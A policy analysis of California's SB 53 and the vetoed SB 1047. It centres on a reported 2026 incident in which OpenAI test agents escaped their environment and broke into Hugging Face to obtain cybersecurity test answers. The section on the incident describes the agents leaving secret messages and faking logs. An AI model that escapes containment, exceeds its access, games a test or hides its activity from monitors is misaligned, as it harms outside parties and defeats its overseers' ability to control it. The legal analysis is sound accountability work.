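This was awkward for safety advocates. SB 53's supporters had hoped other states would copy it, and New York did, but from a stricter starting point. Newsom later boasted on *The Axios Show* that "New York backed into our model", according to PolitiQuote's transcript, *Gavin Newsom*.

### A standard for the whole country?

The disagreement sharpened when people proposed SB 53 as a national standard. ARI called it "a good first step for transparency" but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. ARI repeated some of its criticisms of the state law and added two that were specific to Congress.

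California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year, so it can probably update SB 53's definitions when they go out of date. Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree on the change. ARI therefore wanted a federal agency to be able to adjust which developers and incidents a federal law covers. It also wanted federal experts to have legal authority to respond if they learned that a catastrophe was under way or about to happen. SB 53 sends some reports to an emergency agency but gives the agency no new power to give developers orders.

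ARI supported its case by quoting Newsom, who had said that the bill "does a little, not enough", and added, "I'm just being candid." ARI took the quotation from a post on X by Woodside. By March 2026, when Axios (2026) interviewed him as a possible presidential candidate, Newsom was calling the law a national model that President Donald Trump "should adopt immediately". The two statements are compatible, since a modest law may still be better than no federal law, but they suggest very different expectations of what SB 53 can do.

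Wiener took the more favourable view at a conference in Washington in February 2026, where he argued against Trump's executive order of December 2025. The order aimed to discourage state AI laws even though Congress had passed nothing to replace them. Compared with having no state or federal law, SB 53 would be an improvement for most of the country. Broadband Breakfast reported that Wiener also said it was too soon to judge a law that had been in force for only a month. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, had suggested in Stocktonia that SB 53 might become a "minimum viable product" for a consensus national version.

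The effect of a federal version of SB 53 would depend on whether states could go further. If Congress set it as a national minimum, every state would have at least SB 53's disclosure rules, and New York could keep its shorter deadline. If Congress instead barred states from adding to it, no state could go beyond the compromises of September 2025. Wiener told the same conference that third-party audits might return under California's next governor, but such a bar would prevent that.

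## How the 2026 OpenAI incident changed the judgments

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. An agent is a model that works towards a goal by taking many actions with little supervision. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that about 700 agents joined the attack to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July.

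At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services (OES), told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed.

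Critics had warned in 2025 that SB 53 would miss dangerous events that had not yet hurt anyone. Their main example was stolen model weights, but the first big test of the rule was a company losing control of its own agents. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their systems had also got into other organisations' computers without permission. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

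### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The table applies the incident definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the final text of SB 1047, on the assumption that OpenAI's models were large enough for both bills to cover. That means more than 10^26 training operations and, for SB 1047, more than $100 million in computing costs.

| Kind of incident | What the text requires | Does the OpenAI incident fit? |
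|---|---|---|
| SB 53: access to or theft of weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| SB 53: catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No |
| SB 53: loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| SB 53: deception | Model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |
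| SB 1047: autonomous behaviour | Model acts other than at a user's request | Yes, if it increased the risk of critical harm |
| SB 1047: theft or escape of weights | Weights leave the developer's control or someone gains unauthorised access | No report of this |
| SB 1047: failed controls | Critical failure of technical or administrative controls | Probably, if it increased the risk of critical harm |
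| SB 1047: unauthorised use | Use that causes or materially enables critical harm | No |

Only SB 53's deception category could plausibly have applied to the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception that subverts a developer's monitoring.

SB 53's exemption for evaluations probably did not apply to the OpenAI incident. Mission Local wrote that the law's reporting rules cover incidents "outside of an evaluation", which would seem to exclude anything that happens during a test, but the exemption is much narrower. It applies only to the deception category, and covers only behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills. A company might argue that testing a model's hacking skills always means inviting it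 to get around controls, but such a test is not obviously designed to find out whether the model will deceive its developer.

The harder requirement to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". The type of incident fits SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk well, since it covers both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The problem is scale, because the definition covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

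People could disagree about whether a break-in at one company to get test answers demonstrates a materially higher risk of harm that large. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company and hid their tracks, which arguably could have caused a disaster with a more dangerous target, but the actual damage was nowhere near the threshold. The law does not explain how to measure the increase in risk, and the developer makes the first judgment because it files the report. OES's conclusion was defensible, but the law's text did not require it.

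A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity problem. That is true, but the models themselves carried out this attack, so it was not an ordinary data breach at an AI company.

OES could also have got information from the confidential summaries that companies send it about risks from internal use. But a company summarises only the assessments it has made, which don't have to describe what has gone wrong.

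### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because an incident could trigger the bill in several ways. Based on the reporting, he has a good case. The bill's enrolled text covers autonomous behaviour that no user requested, and the agents' attack on Hugging Face seems a clear example. The text has no exemption for evaluations and does not require injury or deception.

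Developers would also have had a tighter deadline, 72 hours from learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, so a report might have been due well before its public disclosure in July.

But SB 1047 defined every kind of incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the hack exposed a danger without adding to it. SB 53's wording is better here, because the test is whether the behaviour *demonstrates* a higher risk. SB 1047 would have made a report more likely, but it is not certain that Wiener is right.

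Reporting an incident is also different from preventing one. SB 1047 would have given OpenAI a stronger legal reason to secure its test environment, though nobody can know whether OpenAI would have done so. The bill's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was running an internal test. But the bill also set duties that applied before training began. A developer had to take reasonable care to keep the model from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, and its safety protocol had to describe when it would carry out a full shutdown.

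The timing of the audits also weakens the argument that SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. Developers would have had to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2026, but the state's binding rules for those audits were not due until a year later. OpenAI could have complied in 2026 without an auditor starting work there before the summer.

An audit might have mattered more after the hack. SB 1047's auditors would have assessed a developer's internal controls in detail and listed any violations they found, with access to unredacted material. The outside investigators, METR and the research group Redwood Research, had much less freedom. OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

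They also depended on OpenAI for resources. METR's investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and ran on a model from the same family as those in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on State Senator Jerry McNerney's website. OpenAI also decided whether there would be an investigation and set its limits, though none of this makes the findings wrong.

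The audits that legislators removed from SB 53 in September 2025 would not have helped in the OpenAI incident, because they would not have started until 2030, according to the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Without the veto of SB 1047, however, OpenAI might have faced an audit in 2026.

### "It turns out we were right"

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored both bills, told Mission Local that under SB 1047 California could have started to set up mandatory audits, and companies would have been obliged to do more to prevent incidents like this one. He thought METR and Redwood had done a good job but said their report hardly touched on OpenAI's "organizational failures". He said the company seemed to have seen red flags and "continued business as usual". A former OpenAI employee, whom the outlet did not name, made a rough guess that state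 AI policy would be some two years further along if Newsom had signed SB 1047.

Calvin's claim about audits holds up because he said only that the work could have started, which is about as much as SB 1047's timetable allowed. The two-year estimate is harder to check because it would depend on how quickly a state agency wrote the rules and a new board approved them, and on whether companies sued to block them.

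Wiener recalled that opponents had called the bill's supporters "doomers" and dismissed the risks as science fiction. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said. He was then running for Congress, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

He was right that AI systems could soon escape their developer's control and attack another company, and critics who called that science fiction were proved wrong within two years. But SB 1047 was meant to prevent mass casualties and damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the hack caused nothing on that scale. The hack also does not answer the objections in Newsom's veto message, which concerned how the bill chose what to regulate, not whether the dangers were real.

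Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, also called the veto of SB 1047 a mistake. In national security, he told the outlet, "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do". During negotiations with New York's governor, his own bill had lost its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

No one disowns SB 53 in these statements. In 2025 its supporters called it a good law given what Newsom would sign, and one can still believe that while regretting his veto of SB 1047. But they also argued that disclosure would produce the evidence for stronger rules. In the largest incident so far, that evidence came from a voluntary disclosure that SB 53 did not require.

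### "Designed to be updated"

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that questions about the veto ignored SB 53, which he signed a year later. She told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations for updating SB 53, first due by 1 January 2027, deal only with which models and companies the law covers. The department need not consider the definition of a critical safety incident, which did not cover the hack. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) said that under a federal version, an agency should be able to adjust the incident definition as well. The Legislature can amend SB 53 at any time, as it can any state law.

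In August 2024, eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom about SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". When Mission Local contacted them after the hack, most declined to comment or did not respond. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna argued that regulation works better at the federal level. He blamed the incident on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success, and called for an AI Safety Institute to regulate the method.

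Khanna's argument is about which government should act, and it doesn't settle whether the risk was hypothetical. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law when he made it. In 2024 the choice was between a state law and no law, even if a federal regulator might well be better than a Californian one.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described the company as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models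 could not get around a company's internal controls.

The definition would improve on SB 53 in one way, because it depends on what the conduct could do and doesn't require an injury. The Hugging Face hack would easily meet it. But the definition is closely tailored to that hack, so it might not cover an agent that disabled another company's systems without touching confidential information.

SB 53 already covers some events that occur before a model's release. Its incident reports must state whether the event involved internal use, and its definition of a frontier model does not require the model to be on the market. The hack did not have to be reported, mainly because of the law's harm and risk thresholds. A duty to monitor models would therefore not help the state much without a lower threshold for reporting the findings. OpenAI's proposals, as Constantin described them, did not include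 SB 1047's independent audits or its liability for harm.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, a technology chief executive, told him that large companies could absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than their competitors. OpenAI said its own new controls had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is a fair reason to suspect the company's motives, but it doesn't make the proposals bad. SB 53 already exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties, and amendments could keep that exemption.

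### Registered auditors, but no compulsory audits

California did enact two laws on independent checks of AI on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 (chapter 179 of that year's statutes) creates a system for the state to designate "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 (chapter 178) regulates people who audit AI.

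Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework". McNerney, who wrote the bill, said it put one of the Working Group's main recommendations into law. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on choosing and regulating the verification organisations.

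An early version of SB 813 gave companies a reason to volunteer for certification. If an approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have turned reasonable care, the central idea of SB 1047, into partial protection for developers. The final summary of the law contains no such presumption, which is better for victims but gives companies less reason to take part.

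AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if they have a financial interest in it that could reasonably be expected to affect their judgment. Anyone may report an auditor's misconduct through the registry.

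These laws are weak evidence that SB 53 led to something larger, because both began as bills before SB 53 became law and long before the hack. But they do address a practical objection to compulsory audits, that the auditing industry is too young. If a later Legislature wants to require audits by 2030, the state should already have registered auditors and some experience judging their methods.

### Attorney General Bonta goes to court

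California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the hack in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November.

The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that Bonta blamed the hack on the lack of safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) added that he accused the company of making deceptive safety claims. No court has yet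 ruled on these allegations.

Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that harms the public, and it does not depend on SB 53. The accusation of deception could rest on SB 53's ban on misleading statements, on older consumer protection law, or on both. SB 53's $1 million limit on penalties does not apply to claims under other laws.

The state could still investigate and sue even though the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. But Bonta acted on an incident that OpenAI had chosen to reveal, and he sued about four months after the public learned of it. Under SB 1047, he might have received a report within days, and he could have sued over a failure to take reasonable care without having to fit the case into public nuisance law.

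The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, also said in September that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 with its latest model releases. The group claimed that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the promise is in OpenAI's framework, breaking it could bring a penalty even if nobody was harmed.

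SB 53's supporters expected the law to work this way, with outsiders comparing a company's conduct with its published promises. It also partly supports Bauer-Kahan's doubts about compliance. A watchdog can easily notice a missing document, but it would have much more trouble discovering that a company ignored its security rules during an internal test.

### The model spreads

Other states have adopted laws similar to SB 53, but strengthening it has been harder. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three states with frontier AI laws by October: California, New York and Illinois. It described all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, described an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cited similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

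The most detailed defence of the approach was *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published on 10 November, three months after the OES hearing. It called SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the "final chapter", and argued that evidence from the law would help policymakers make better decisions. It also said that California needed to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and still had to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

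Some of the writers had helped design the approach they were judging. Scott Singer, the lead writer, had worked on the Working Group report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had co-led the group. By the time Carnegie published its report, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic and another contributor had moved to OES. Because the writers had good reason to think well of the law, their call for better incident reporting carries some extra weight. For the same reason, their description of SB 53 as combining flexibility with "independent accountability" calls for more caution, and it is hard to reconcile with the law's lack of compulsory audits.

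Wiener won the November election to succeed Nancy Pelosi in Congress, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*, so he will not be in Sacramento to write the next version. On 3 September he had joined Bores and other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow AI development, a bigger demand than anything in SB 1047. He did not ask for a complete pause, telling Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download and modify open-source models.
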